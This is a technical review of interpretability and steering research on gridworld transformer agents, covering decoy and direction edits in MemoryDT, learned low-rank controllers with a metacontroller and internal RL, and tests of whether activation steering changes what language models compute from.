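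The same method gave different results for the targets. The first two components explain 83.69% of the variance. One reflects the target layout as the agent sees it from the start, and the other as the agent sees it from the end of the corridor. MemoryDT thus seems to represent the same layout along two separate directions, depending on where the agent stands, and there is only weak evidence of a general target feature.

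The target layout is harder to edit than the instruction. The agent sees the targets in several frames on its way down the corridor, so changing one frame would leave contradictory information in the others. The instruction is visible only in the first frame on the usual route, so a single edit there can change all the information the network has received about it. Bloom and Bailey intervened only on the instruction feature.

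Two errors in the post affect these coordinates. Its list of edited frames gives the second decoy's square (described below) as (2,4) instead of (4,2) both times it appears, and another passage places the targets at (1,2) and (5,2) in both views. The correct coordinates follow from the geometry of the corridor. An agent looking back from the split sees the instruction at (4,2), and an agent standing at the split has the targets level with it, at (1,6) and (5,6), which matches the post's list of clusters. The post also calls the same component PC1 in some places and PC0 in others, and it misnumbers some of its references to plots.

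### Four layouts at two requested returns

In the test, the agent had taken four steps forward from the start and had to turn left or right. The experimenters changed only the first frame and recorded the logit for left minus the logit for right at the current observation. They tested all four combinations of instruction and target layout at requested returns of 0.892 and 0, for eight conditions in total.

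Each condition had five versions of the first frame:

| First frame | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | negative control |
| Real instruction swapped for the other object | positive control |
| Original plus one decoy at (0,5) | test |
| Original plus one decoy at (4,2) | test |
| Original plus both decoys | test |

The decoys are balls if the instruction is a key, and keys if it is a ball. When the instruction is a key, the frame with both decoys has a key where the agent saw the instruction and balls in two places where it could have seen the instruction only later, from other positions. No frame like this occurred in training.

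Bloom and Bailey added only the vector for the object, not its colour. Since the observation token is a sum, adding a decoy to the frame is the same as adding its vector to the residual stream at that token's position before the first layer. A decoy edit is therefore a residual-stream edit that an experimenter can also describe in terms of objects on squares.

This design varies the requested return and the instruction feature together in one model, which few experiments on gridworld decision transformers do. Suppose the instruction is a key and an edit makes the network treat it as a ball. Under a request for 0.892, the agent should go to the ball and earn nothing. Under a request for 0, it should avoid the ball and go to the key, earning the full reward even though the user requested none. The edit should therefore send the agent to different objects under the two requests, whereas an edit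 that only made balls attractive would send it to the ball under both.

Bloom and Bailey report that MemoryDT mostly follows this pattern, turning towards the target that matches the instruction feature at the high return and the opposite way at the low return. Their layouts help rule out a simple bias towards one side, because the same change of instruction has to turn the agent right in one layout and left in the other.

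Bloom and Bailey calculated restored logit differences separately for each requested return, with the original frame as the base and the swapped instruction as the target. These scores measure how well an edit imitates a real change of instruction at a fixed return, not whether editing the instruction redirects the agent more reliably than changing the requested return. The unedited runs at 0.892 and 0 contain the data for that comparison, but Bloom and Bailey do not make it.

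### What the decoys did

With both decoys in the frame, most restored logit differences were around 0.80 to 0.90, and the best was 0.92. These two objects, which the agent never saw, had most of the effect of changing the instruction, even though the original instruction was still in place.

Adding up the contributions to the feature explains the shortfall. Suppose the real key contributes $+a$ along the feature, and a ball on the same square would contribute $-a$. Replacing the key with the ball then changes the total by $-2a$. Adding two decoy balls that contribute $-b$ and $-c$ changes it by $-(b + c)$, which matches the swap only if $b + c = 2a$. Bloom and Bailey measured the components and found that the two decoys moved the feature less than the swap did. If the logit difference changed linearly with the feature, a restored share of 0.85 would correspond to $b + c = 1.7a$.

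The experiment used two decoys because, by the same arithmetic, one ball as strong as the real key would only cancel the key and leave the feature at zero, halfway between the two instructions. A single decoy should therefore restore about half of the difference. It did in about half of the cases, but in some of the others it had almost no effect.

The clearest mismatch came when the instruction was a ball, the targets were a ball on the left and a key on the right, and the requested return was 0. Adding a key at (0,5) achieved 0.43, and adding one at (4,2) achieved 0.03. From the post's wording, these seem to be fractions of the effect of adding both keys. If so, additive effects would sum to 1, but these sum to 0.46, so more than half of the joint effect appeared only when both keys were present.

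This result does not necessarily count against the instruction feature, because a curve that stays flat for small changes and then rises steeply would also produce it. If the key at (4,2) moved the feature almost to the steep part and the key at (0,5) moved it slightly further, onto the slope, a small difference between the decoys would make a large difference to the logits.

There is some reason to prefer this explanation over a simple difference in strength, because a key vector at (4,2) adds the same amount of the feature regardless of the targets and the requested return. If one decoy were just much weaker, it should be weaker in every condition with a ball instruction. Only the shape of the response, or some effect of the decoys outside the feature, can vary between conditions.

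Bloom and Bailey compare their results with activation addition, a technique for steering language models by adding vectors to their activations. With that technique, adding the difference between two activations works better than adding one alone. They suggest that this may be because a single added vector, like a single decoy, has to overcome the opposite feature already in the original input. They also speculate, but did not test, that many objects with small amounts of the instruction feature, perhaps twenty, could together reverse it.

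The list of frames lacks a useful control, with balls added on squares whose vectors contain little of the instruction feature. If the feature is responsible for the decoys' effect, those balls should hardly change the turn, however strange the frame looks. The published edits show that two well-chosen decoys work, but not how much an arbitrary extra object would change the turn.

### Editing the direction itself

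A decoy's vector contains other components besides the instruction feature. To isolate the feature, Bloom and Bailey also edited it directly. If $o$ is the first frame's observation token, an experimenter can set its component along $f$ to any value $c$ by computing

$$o' = o + (c - f \cdot o)\,f$$

which leaves everything at right angles to $f$ unchanged. A negative $c$ then stands for one instruction, a positive $c$ for the other, and the size of $c$ for the strength of the signal. Like the decoys, this edit acts at one observation position before any layer has run. A change of request from 0.892 to 0, by contrast, shifts the stream at nine return positions. The patching results described above fit this choice of site, because information about the instruction starts at the first observation and moves from there to the current one.

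Repeating the edit with different values gives a dose–response curve, which plots the logit difference against the feature's value. In most conditions, reversing the sign of the feature reversed the preferred turn, but the curves varied in shape. With a ball instruction, the ball on the left, the key on the right and a requested return of 0.892, the curve looked S-shaped, levelling off at both ends. With a key instruction, the key on the left, the ball on the right and a requested return of 0, it looked closer to a straight line. Bloom and Bailey suggest this may be because different mechanisms use the feature in different conditions. The two examples differ in instruction, target layout and requested return, so we can't tell from them which factor changes the shape.

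Training also does little to make the network respond consistently between the two extremes. On the usual route, the first frame contains either a key or a ball at (2,6), so intermediate values are outside the network's training data, much as a requested return of −0.5 is outside the obstacle model's.

The shape of the response matters when using such an edit for control. If the response is nearly linear, a weak edit has a proportionately weak effect, but if it is S-shaped, a weak edit may do nothing and a slightly stronger one may reverse the turn. A strength chosen in one layout could therefore fail in another, and measuring only the edit's effect on the feature would not reveal the problem.

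### The layout where the turn does not reverse

Reversing the feature did not reverse the turn at a requested return of 0.892 when the key was on the left and the ball on the right. Bloom and Bailey conclude that MemoryDT does not quite compute the XOR of instruction and targets, and they leave the cause to future work.

Behaviour that Bloom had reported five months earlier is a likely explanation. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the "look back" occurs in this target layout when the instruction is a key and the request is about 0.9. The model hardly distinguishes left from right there. In Bloom's patching experiment on this layout, the logit difference was −0.066 with a key instruction and −8.275 with a ball. Bloom labels both figures as measured at a requested return of 0, but, for the reasons given above, they fit a request of 0.90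 better. If they were measured at 0.90, even a real change of instruction does not make left the preferred turn at that request, because both values are negative.

On this account, the edit may work as intended without changing the preferred turn. Bloom and Bailey do not connect their result with the look back, but the layout and the return match.

Like the patch on the return, an edit here could restore much of the logit difference without reversing the turn. On the same figures, closing 85% of the gap from a ball instruction to a key instruction, a typical share for a pair of decoys, would leave a logit difference of about −1.30. A right turn would still be about 3.7 times as probable as a left turn.

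### Does the feature explain everything the decoys do?

Bloom and Bailey measured the instruction feature in each frame with decoys, plotted it against the logit difference, and compared these plots with the curves from the direct edits. The two sets looked very similar, and the direct edits gave the clearer pattern. From this they concluded that the instruction feature "entirely explains" the results with decoys.

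To see what this claim requires, split the decoys' combined vector $\Delta$ into two parts:

$$\Delta = (f \cdot \Delta)\,f + \Delta_\perp$$

The first part changes the instruction feature. The second, $\Delta_\perp$, contains everything else, possibly including whatever the second principal component represents or a signal that the agent has looked back. The claim is that $\Delta_\perp$ does not affect the turn.

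The most direct test is to add the decoys and cancel their effect on the feature, so that only $\Delta_\perp$ remains. If the feature fully explains the decoys' effect on behavior, the network should then act as it does on the original frame. Bloom and Bailey do not report this test. Their direct edits show that changing the feature is enough to move the logits, but the decoys may also move them in other ways.

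The similar curves are still better evidence than they may seem. A frame with two decoys differs only by $\Delta_\perp$, the rest of the decoys' vector, from a frame without decoys in which an experimenter has set the feature to the same value. If the two frames always produced the same logit difference, $\Delta_\perp$ would have no effect at that value of the feature. It could have an effect at the original value only if the two parts of the vector interacted.

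The strength of the comparison depends on how closely the points agree, but the post gives no measure of the error. Each condition also has only three frames with decoys, which is few for comparing curves. An effect of 10% or 20% could easily go unnoticed. The uneven results with single decoys are the natural place to look for such an effect. If the feature is the full explanation, the frames that scored 0.43 and 0.03 should both lie on the direct-edit curve for that condition, each at its own value of the feature.

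The unedited instructions allow another check of the same kind. Frames with the same targets but different instructions, key or ball, differ in the vectors at (2,6). If the direction captures everything the network uses about the instruction, setting the feature to the same value in both frames should produce the same turn. If the logits still differed, part of the instruction would lie outside the direction that PCA found. On the published evidence, the feature probably accounts for most of the decoys' effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for the effect "entirely".

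### From one turn to a whole episode

All these measurements concern one decision. Bloom and Bailey do not report how often an edited agent reached the other object, so their results do not quite demonstrate retargeting as defined here.

On the usual route the gap is probably small, because only a turn and a short walk remain. Bloom found that the agent goes forward after turning even if it preferred the other direction a step earlier, so an edit that reverses the turn should usually send the agent to the other object. The edit also stays relevant during these steps, since the first frame is still within the nine-timestep context. The experimenter would have to reapply it each time the network runs, because the program recomputes the residual stream from the stored inputs. Decoys stored in the recorded frame would persist without being reapplied.

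The edit is harder to maintain if the model looks back at the instruction. Suppose the real instruction is a ball, the key is on the left, and an edit makes the network treat the instruction as a key. The model may turn right twice, as it does for a real key, and see the unedited ball at (4,2). Its context would then contain an edited key sighting and a real ball sighting of the same object. The test of a single turn doesn't show which would determine the model's next action. An experimenter could edit the new frame too, but correcting every later sighting is less convenient than changing a single observation.

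Complete episodes would also show whether the edited agent remains competent. The logit difference compares only left and right, not the model's five other actions. An edit could restore that difference but also make useless actions such as "drop" more likely, so that the agent wasted time at the split. This is a particular concern when the requested return is 0, because MemoryDT already gives those actions some probability.

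### The same decoys in a second model

Bloom and Bailey repeated the decoy test on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same data. It uses gated MLPs, which multiply one set of internal signals by another before writing to the residual stream. The decoys worked at least as well in this variant. Adding both decoys came closer to the effect of swapping the real instruction, and in some cases exceeded it.

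The effect of a single decoy again depended on its position. In the same condition as before, with a ball instruction, the ball on the left and a request for 0, a key at (0,5) had a larger effect than one at (4,2). The plot's caption gives the request as 0.892, so the post is inconsistent about which runs it shows. An imbalance that recurs in a separately trained network is less likely to be an accident of one set of weights. It may come from the shared training data, for instance if the recorded agents saw the instruction more often from one of these positions than from the other.

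The choice of objects and squares transferred to the second model. Each model has its own vectors for those objects, so the direction $f$ from MemoryDT would be meaningless in the second model unless both had happened to learn the same coordinates. Bloom and Bailey do not report a PCA or a direct edit for the second model. Their result suggests that both models learned to group the same sightings of the instruction, which they acknowledge is unsurprising for two such similar models. Training on a different record of the task would be a stronger test.

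Bloom and Bailey also interpret the decoys as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. The decoys exploit a sensible strategy, whereas adversarial examples often seem to reveal a meaningless flaw. The network adds up evidence about the instruction from every square where it might appear, which works as long as each frame contains only one instruction. To resist the decoys, it would have to check whether the instructions it detected were compatible, and they expect this would require more complicated circuits that are harder to interpret.

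### What happened to the planned follow-up

Bloom and Bailey planned to trace the circuits that use the instruction feature, explain why the turn sometimes fails to reverse, and study more trajectories. Neither appears to have published that work. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024), Bailey writes that Bloom did almost all the analysis in their joint post. Bailey contributed engineering and figures, then left interpretability for a job with the UK government's AI task force.

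Bloom moved on to language models. His *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, from February 2024, provides tools for finding features in GPT-2, and ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac* lists a benchmark for such tools among his 2025 papers. Other researchers have since studied memory in DreamerV3, a recurrent agent that learns a model of its environment. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) found that small subnetworks in the agent store and act on memory. DreamerV3 is not a decision transformer, so the study does not test whether MemoryDT's instruction feature would appear in other decision transformers.

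## Trained controllers in gridworld transformers that receive no return

The instruction edits in MemoryDT changed a single turn. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google tried to keep an agent on a chosen course for much longer. They froze a trained transformer, then trained controllers, small maps that modify its residual stream so that it pursues a particular subgoal.

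Their transformer closely resembles a decision transformer. It learns to predict the next action of recorded agents, but its input contains only the observations so far, with no return or goal. It therefore learns how often recorded agents took each action, without reweighting by return. A user has no requested return to change, so redirecting the model requires an edit.

### A task with hidden goals

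The board is a 7 by 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls in random places. The agent moves up, down, left or right and must step on coloured squares in a particular order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The observation includes the board and the agent's position, but not which colours the agent has visited or which comes next.

The colours form four fixed pairs, here called A, B, C and D. Each pair is a subgoal, which means visiting its first colour and then its second. The recorded agents take shortest paths and complete three subgoals per episode, in one of 16 orders. The list of orders follows a strict pattern:

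| Subgoal just completed | Next subgoal in training | Next subgoal in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | C or D | B |
| B | A or D | C |
| C | A or B | D |
| D | B or C | A |

The test sequence is A, B, C, D, A, B. It is twice as long as any training sequence, and none of its five transitions occurs in the training data.

Since the goal $g$ is hidden, a well-trained network has to average over the goals that fit the history:

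$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, g)$$

Suppose the agent has just completed A, and moving up has probability 0.9 on the way to C and 0.1 on the way to D. The network should then give moving up a probability of 0.5. Subgoal B contributes almost nothing to this probability, because B never followed A in training. A controller for B has to make the network act as if $P(B \mid h)$ were 1, even when the history makes other subgoals more likely.

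Kobayashi and colleagues also built a version for a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, on a 4 by 4 board with four coloured squares. That version uses a recurrent network as its base model, so the transformer results come only from the gridworld.

### Reading the current subgoal

A linear probe tests whether the residual stream contains the subgoal in a simple form. The probe is a matrix $W$ that turns the stream $e$ into one score per subgoal, and the experimenters train it on labelled episodes without changing the transformer:

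$$P(g \mid e) = \operatorname{softmax}(We)$$

Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes at every layer of a six-layer transformer with a width of 256 and averaged the results over ten separately trained copies. Probe accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% around the middle. It fell again near the output if the transformer had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

With four equally common subgoals, guessing would be right 25% of the time. No observer could reach 100%, because an agent's first few steps often fit several subgoals. But once the agent has visited the first colour of a pair, an observer who remembers the visit knows the subgoal. If the two halves of each subgoal take equally long, that observer would be right about 71% of the time, even without using the agent's heading. The linear probe's 50% accuracy means that either the transformer tracks the subgoal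 imperfectly or it stores part of the information in a form the probe misses.

The decline near the output is less surprising. The last layers have to produce the next action, and once they have computed "up", producing it no longer requires information about whether the trip is to C or D.

### One matrix per subgoal

To control the transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues gave each subgoal $g$ its own matrix $U_g$ and changed the residual stream at every timestep to

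$$e \leftarrow e + U_g e$$

Each matrix has rank 16, so it reads at most 16 quantities from the residual stream and writes along at most 16 directions. It has 8,192 parameters, compared with 65,536 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size. The controller acts halfway through the layers.

In training, the experimenters labelled each timestep of a recorded episode with its true subgoal and applied the matching matrix. They adjusted only the matrices, to make the recorded actions more probable. At test time they supplied the true subgoals in the new order. The controlled transformers could solve these longer tasks by combining the learned controllers. Across base models with 4, 6 and 8 layers, longer pretraining generally made the controllers generalise better. Increasing weight decay also helped, up to a point.

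The matrix does more than a fixed vector could. Adding a vector $v$ shifts every state by the same amount, but the shift $U_g e$ depends on the state. The simplest case is a rank-one matrix, $U = ab^\top$, which gives

$$e \leftarrow e + (b \cdot e)\,a$$

This edit adds $a$ to the stream, scaled by the stream's dot product with $b$. If $b = f$ and $a = -2f$ for a unit vector $f$, the edit reverses the sign of the component along $f$. Adding a fixed vector along $f$, such as MemoryDT's instruction direction, instead shifts that component the same way whatever its sign. A matrix can also have the effect of a fixed vector $v$ if some component of the stream is constant, because it can add $v$ in proportion to that component.

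*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between fixed vectors and learned low-rank edits whose effect scales with the current state. The extra flexibility of low-rank edits helps with control but makes a successful edit harder to interpret. If adding one vector works, that vector is a candidate for the subgoal's representation, whereas a rank-16 matrix may detect several situations and respond to each differently.

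### Why the best layer for reading can be the wrong one for control

A controller works only if the rest of the network responds to the subgoal, whereas a probe only requires the subgoal to be present. After the last layer, only a linear map to the action scores remains, so an edit there would have to supply the correct move itself. The move towards blue depends on where blue is, where the agent is and which walls are between them. If the agent was heading for red, the transformer's last layer may no longer contain the route to blue.

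The middle of the network is a sensible place for a controller, even if a probe can read the subgoal just as well from a deeper layer. After an edit halfway through a six-layer transformer, the three remaining layers can combine the edited subgoal with the board and compute a route. Since the controller acts at every timestep, these layers also attend to earlier positions that carry the same edit. An edit before the first layer leaves more layers to use it, but the network has not yet computed a subgoal from the history, so later layers may compute the original one and write it back into the residual stream.

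Work on other agents shows that information about an agent's choices can be readable from the residual stream even when editing the stream fails to control them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a readout from the residual stream predicted how concentrated an agent's action probabilities were, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out data. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same length. The comparison is imperfect because the readout predicted how settled the choice was, while the steering was meant to change which action the agent chose. The negative result also applies only to the interventions tested at that site.

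Choosing an edit site by its readability can still save time. *RoboIRS* (2026) edits robot policies at the site where a linear classifier best separates successes from failures, because testing every site would take too many runs. But it warns that a direction that distinguishes two outcomes need not cause either, and it chooses the sign of the edit by experiment.

A readable feature may only describe the action the network is about to take. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a transformer with the same depth and width as the gridworld model. Their agent has to infer from accepted and rejected moves which of two rules sorts shapes into buckets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features, on the agent's decision states. For each bucket, features that were at least 80% precise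 covered every held-out decision to choose it. But the researchers also trained the features to reconstruct the agent's action scores, and they analysed saved activations without editing them. An observer can therefore read the agent's choice from the features, but the study did not test whether changing them would change the rule the agent follows.

### Finding controllers without labels

The first set of controllers depends on someone labelling the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues remove that requirement with a metacontroller, a second network that watches the frozen transformer and learns which matrices to apply. For each recorded episode it works as follows:

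1. It reads the transformer's residual stream at the middle layer for the whole episode, including timesteps that are still in the future, and summarises them in one vector.
2. At each timestep $t$, an encoder combines this summary with the current state and a memory of earlier ones. It outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve in eight dimensions.
3. The program draws a proposed code $\tilde z_t$ from that distribution.
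4. A switching unit, which cannot see the future, outputs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The code in use becomes $z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$.
5. A decoder turns $z_t$ into a matrix $U_t$, and the transformer continues from $e_t + U_t e_t$.

The old code stays in use when $\beta_t$ is near 0, and a new one replaces it when $\beta_t$ is near 1. During training only, the metacontroller also receives future timesteps, because the start of a trip to red may look exactly like the start of a trip to green.

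That access creates an obvious way to cheat. An encoder that knows the next action could pass it along at every timestep, and the transformer would predict perfectly without the codes having anything to do with subgoals. The training loss therefore charges for information:

$$L = \sum_t \left[-\ln P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)\right]$$

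The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, measures how far the proposed distribution departs from a standard normal distribution. In one dimension, a proposal with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 adds about 2.7 to this term before weighting. Sending such a proposal at each of ten timesteps adds 27, compared with 2.7 for sending it once and then holding it, because proposals that the switching unit does not use can stay at the standard distribution and contribute nothing. The loss contains no explicit penalty on switching, but it favors codes that remain useful for many steps.

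In the example episodes that Kobayashi and colleagues plot, $\beta_t$ stays close to 0 and jumps towards 1 when the recorded agent begins a new subgoal. They describe the segmentation as essentially perfect. To test whether a code carries the same meaning elsewhere, they collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then applied them on new boards, starting at timestep 30. This raised the rate of reaching the chosen colour from 23% to 36%. On a transition missing from the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

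These results are evidence of retargeting, since the ant sometimes turned back from one colour and walked to another, but it still missed the chosen colour in most attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute these misses partly to the noisy way they collected the codes. A clean division of recorded episodes therefore doesn't guarantee that a single code will reliably control a new episode.

### Learning a new sequence by trial and error

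Trial and error can produce better codes. In what Kobayashi and colleagues call internal RL, a new policy replaces the encoder that saw the future. The policy picks a code from the history alone, the decoder turns the code into a matrix, and the transformer acts under that matrix until the switching unit triggers the choice of another code. Only this policy is trained. The reward is 1 for completing the whole test sequence and 0 otherwise.

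The scheme works with far fewer decisions, because an episode can last 100 moves but the test sequence has only six subgoals. In a simplified case with a single code per episode, Kobayashi and colleagues show that the noise in an ordinary policy update grows with the number of timesteps, while the noise in the internal update depends on the size of the code instead.

They compared internal RL with four alternatives:

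| Method | Difference from internal RL | Result on the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | | high success rate |
| Ordinary RL | fine-tunes the pretrained model by choosing individual moves | does not learn |
| Forced switching | chooses a new code at every timestep | some early success, but does not learn |
| Joint training | trains the base model and metacontroller together | stays near zero |
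| CompILE | uses an earlier method for dividing demonstrations into subgoals | stays near zero |

The plotted result for internal RL is the median of 30 runs, from three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. The team chose the settings with the best median performance for every method, so all the curves may slightly overstate how well the methods perform.

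Ordinary RL fails because the pretrained model completes the test sequence by chance only about once in a million episodes. That rate would correspond to taking each of the five unfamiliar transitions about 6% of the time, if everything else went well. In a million episodes, the learner has a 37% chance of never succeeding.

Forced switching, the more informative comparison, began with a much higher success rate than ordinary RL, though the rate was still so low that it was visible only on a logarithmic plot. Random edits to the residual stream therefore help an agent explore even when the code changes at every step. The agent needed longer-lasting codes to turn those early successes into a reliable policy.

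### Joint training destroys the subgoals

When Kobayashi and colleagues let the transformer adapt to the metacontroller by training both at once, the loss still fell, but at most values of $\alpha$ the metacontroller switched only once, at the start of the episode.

The information penalty suggests why. Suppose each code names one of four equally common subgoals. Three such codes incur a total penalty of at least $3 \ln 4 \approx 4.16$ units. A single code for the whole episode's plan has only 16 possibilities to cover, so its penalty can be as low as $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. A trainable base model can learn to unpack this code into three subgoals, but a frozen one never learned such a format, so the metacontroller has to work with what the frozen model's layers already respond to. The single code is useless for the test, which requires a plan outside those 16.

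The gridworld version of this comparison started both networks from random weights, so it removed pretraining as well as freezing. In the ant experiment, the base model started from its pretrained weights and joint training still failed, which is more direct evidence that freezing is the important step. The supporting analysis used only one pretrained model per environment, and the team judged by eye whether the switches matched the subgoals.

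### How much competence comes from the controller?

A controller that had learned the task by itself could retarget the transformer by controlling its actions, and that success would reveal little about the transformer's own abilities.

Better data could give the controller such an advantage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the metacontroller discovered better codes from cleaner demonstrations. For the ant, they trained it on the expert's average action at each step, while the base model had learned from actions sampled with noise. Some of the controlled ant's competence could therefore come from the metacontroller's cleaner data. This is less of a concern in the gridworld, where the main experiments trained both on noise-free shortest paths. In a separate gridworld test, the team mixed random moves into the base model's training data, and the controllers still generalised well. If those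 controllers learned from clean paths, they may have corrected some of the noise themselves.

The added parameters are a weaker explanation for the labelled controllers. Four matrices of rank 16 contain about 33,000 numbers, roughly 1% of the 3.1 million weights in the transformer's attention and MLP layers. A fixed linear map at one position also cannot search for a route around walls on a random board, so the later layers must compute the route to any target it specifies.

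The metacontroller is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it includes a memory, a switching unit and a nonlinear decoder. Under internal RL, it also works with a recurrent policy that observes the transformer's state and could, in principle, learn to steer individual moves. The switching unit limits this by holding each matrix for many steps, during which the transformer has to respond to new positions.

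Several comparisons also suggest that the result depends on the base model's pretraining. Controllers with the same design and training generalise better when the transformer has been pretrained for longer, which would be unexpected if the controllers had learned the task on their own. Joint training and CompILE failed despite having comparable capacity for control. CompILE started from the pretrained weights, but its code-generating module read the raw observations and the base model continued to train. A more direct test of how much pretraining contributes would be to fit the same matrices to a frozen transformer with random weights and compare it with the pretrained one.

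On balance, the gridworld evidence suggests that the transformer supplies most of the ability to reach a coloured square, and the controller selects which square to reach. Without the controller, the transformer almost never completes the test sequence, so being able to reach each subgoal is not enough to reach them in a new order.

### Replications and return-conditioned models

There is little independent confirmation so far. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates a public re-implementation by the developer lucidrains to 27 December 2025. The package's PyPI page, *metacontroller pytorch*, credits the contributor Diego Calanzone with reproducing interpretable segmentation in BabyAI, another gridworld. The page gives no success rates and describes work on the coloured-square environment as ongoing. Segmentation is also the easier part of the claim, since a metacontroller can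 divide recorded episodes correctly without being able to redirect new ones.

No published work appears to have applied these controllers to a model that receives a return. MemoryDT would be a natural candidate, with one matrix for "go to the key" and another for "go to the ball". Testing each matrix with a high requested return and with a requested return of zero, as Bloom and Bailey did with their decoys, would show whether the matrix overrides the return or only alters the instruction.

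## What a successful edit shows about the computation

Kobayashi and colleagues' controllers changed where an agent went, and the decoys in MemoryDT changed which way the agent turned. An edit can have these effects by changing information the network uses to choose an action, or by changing the action scores more directly. Researchers have no settled standard for telling these two mechanisms apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standards of interpretability research as still evolving.

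### An action, an outcome or a variable

In a MemoryDT episode where the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, an edit might make the agent prefer right at the split.

An experimenter can show that the edit changed an action just by comparing the action probabilities with and without it. Adding the output vector for "right" after the last layer would pass this test, regardless of what the network had computed about keys and balls.

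To show that the edit changed the outcome, the experimenter has to run complete episodes, as the definition of retargeting requires. Such evidence exists for the controllers but not for the decoys.

A third possible claim is that the edit changed the variable the network uses to choose the outcome. If the edit replaced "key" with "ball", the later layers should respond to the new value as they do to a real ball instruction. The experimenter can test this by changing something the network combines with the instruction, such as the target positions, and checking whether the turn changes accordingly.

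Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. An edit that forced "right" and then "forward" would send the agent to the ball without changing any such variable. An edit could also replace the instruction perfectly without changing the preferred turn, as may have happened in the "look back" layout.

### A language model that computes from an edited state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the claim about variables in a puzzle with eight states. Each state consists of a hidden bit and a visible part with four possible values. The visible part depends only on which moves the player has made, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move.

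The experimenters gave the model a correct record up to some point, then edited the residual stream at the token for the hidden bit. They added the average difference between the bit's two values, restricted to 16 directions, and left the printed token unchanged. A model that computes from the edited value should predict $m(\tilde s)$, the next move from the edited state, instead of $m(s)$, the next move from the printed state.

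The puzzle has two versions, with different rules for updating the hidden bit.

| Test | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Same, after a random edit of equal rank | about 2% | about 2% |
| Lead of the supplied move over an alternative move | 57 points | 68 points |
| Model follows the current move when a copied state came with a conflicting answer | 80% | 90% |

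The last two tests matter most for the claim about variables. An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer would not produce different answers for different moves. When the model wrote its own record, and among runs that were correct up to the edit, its final answer also followed the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases. Shih and colleagues repeated the main tests in a second language model, Mistral-7B, and found higher agreement.

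They also compared this model with one trained on the same puzzles to give only the final answer. In both models, the hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token because it was the printed token itself. But editing the bit in the answer-only model left the next state at chance, so a model does not necessarily use a readable value in this way.

In MemoryDT, the target layout plays the role of the next move. Swapping the targets after an edit is a weaker test, however, because under the three-factor analysis an edit of the instruction and an edit of the represented return would both pass it.

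### Steering at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then tested Function Vectors, a common steering method that averages the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts demonstrating a task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out puzzle cases. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions they had used to edit the hidden bit.

They next had Qwen2.5-7B change verbs from present to past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The table shows how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer over 64 prompts. A score of 1 is the effect of copying in activations from the unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer.

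| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Real activation copied in at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Another task's vector, equal length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, equal length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. The usual steering vectors were 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answers without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. Subtracting an added vector a few layers later removed its task-specific effect, so the model had not converted the vector into a lasting state of its own within those layers.

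This result is narrow. The experimenters picked one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, and they changed only the last token, so the natural state may be spread over other positions or layers. Results from language models with billions of parameters also may not carry over to gridworld transformers with one or three layers. The decoys in MemoryDT already differ in one respect. They moved the instruction feature less than a real instruction swap did, so their success doesn't depend on an unnaturally large push along that direction.

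### Controls for a gridworld edit

Adding random vectors of the same length as the edit tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. For an edit that makes MemoryDT treat a key instruction as a ball, an experimenter could add 100 such vectors to the first observation, one at a time, and count how many reverse the turn. This control is easy to pass, because in 256 dimensions a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with any given direction. The Qwen results show that passing it is not enough, since the random vector had little effect but another task's vector worked better than the right one. A harder comparison in MemoryDT would use the difference between two ordinary views of the corridor, rescaled to the same length as the edit.

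Testing an edit at a range of strengths can show whether it changes the agent's behaviour in the same way as changing the requested return. In the obstacle model, as an edit meant to lower the represented return gradually moves it from 0.9 to −1, the agent should at some point avoid both the obstacles and the goal, as it does at 0. If the agent goes straight from entering the goal to hitting obstacles, the edit is probably changing something other than the represented return.

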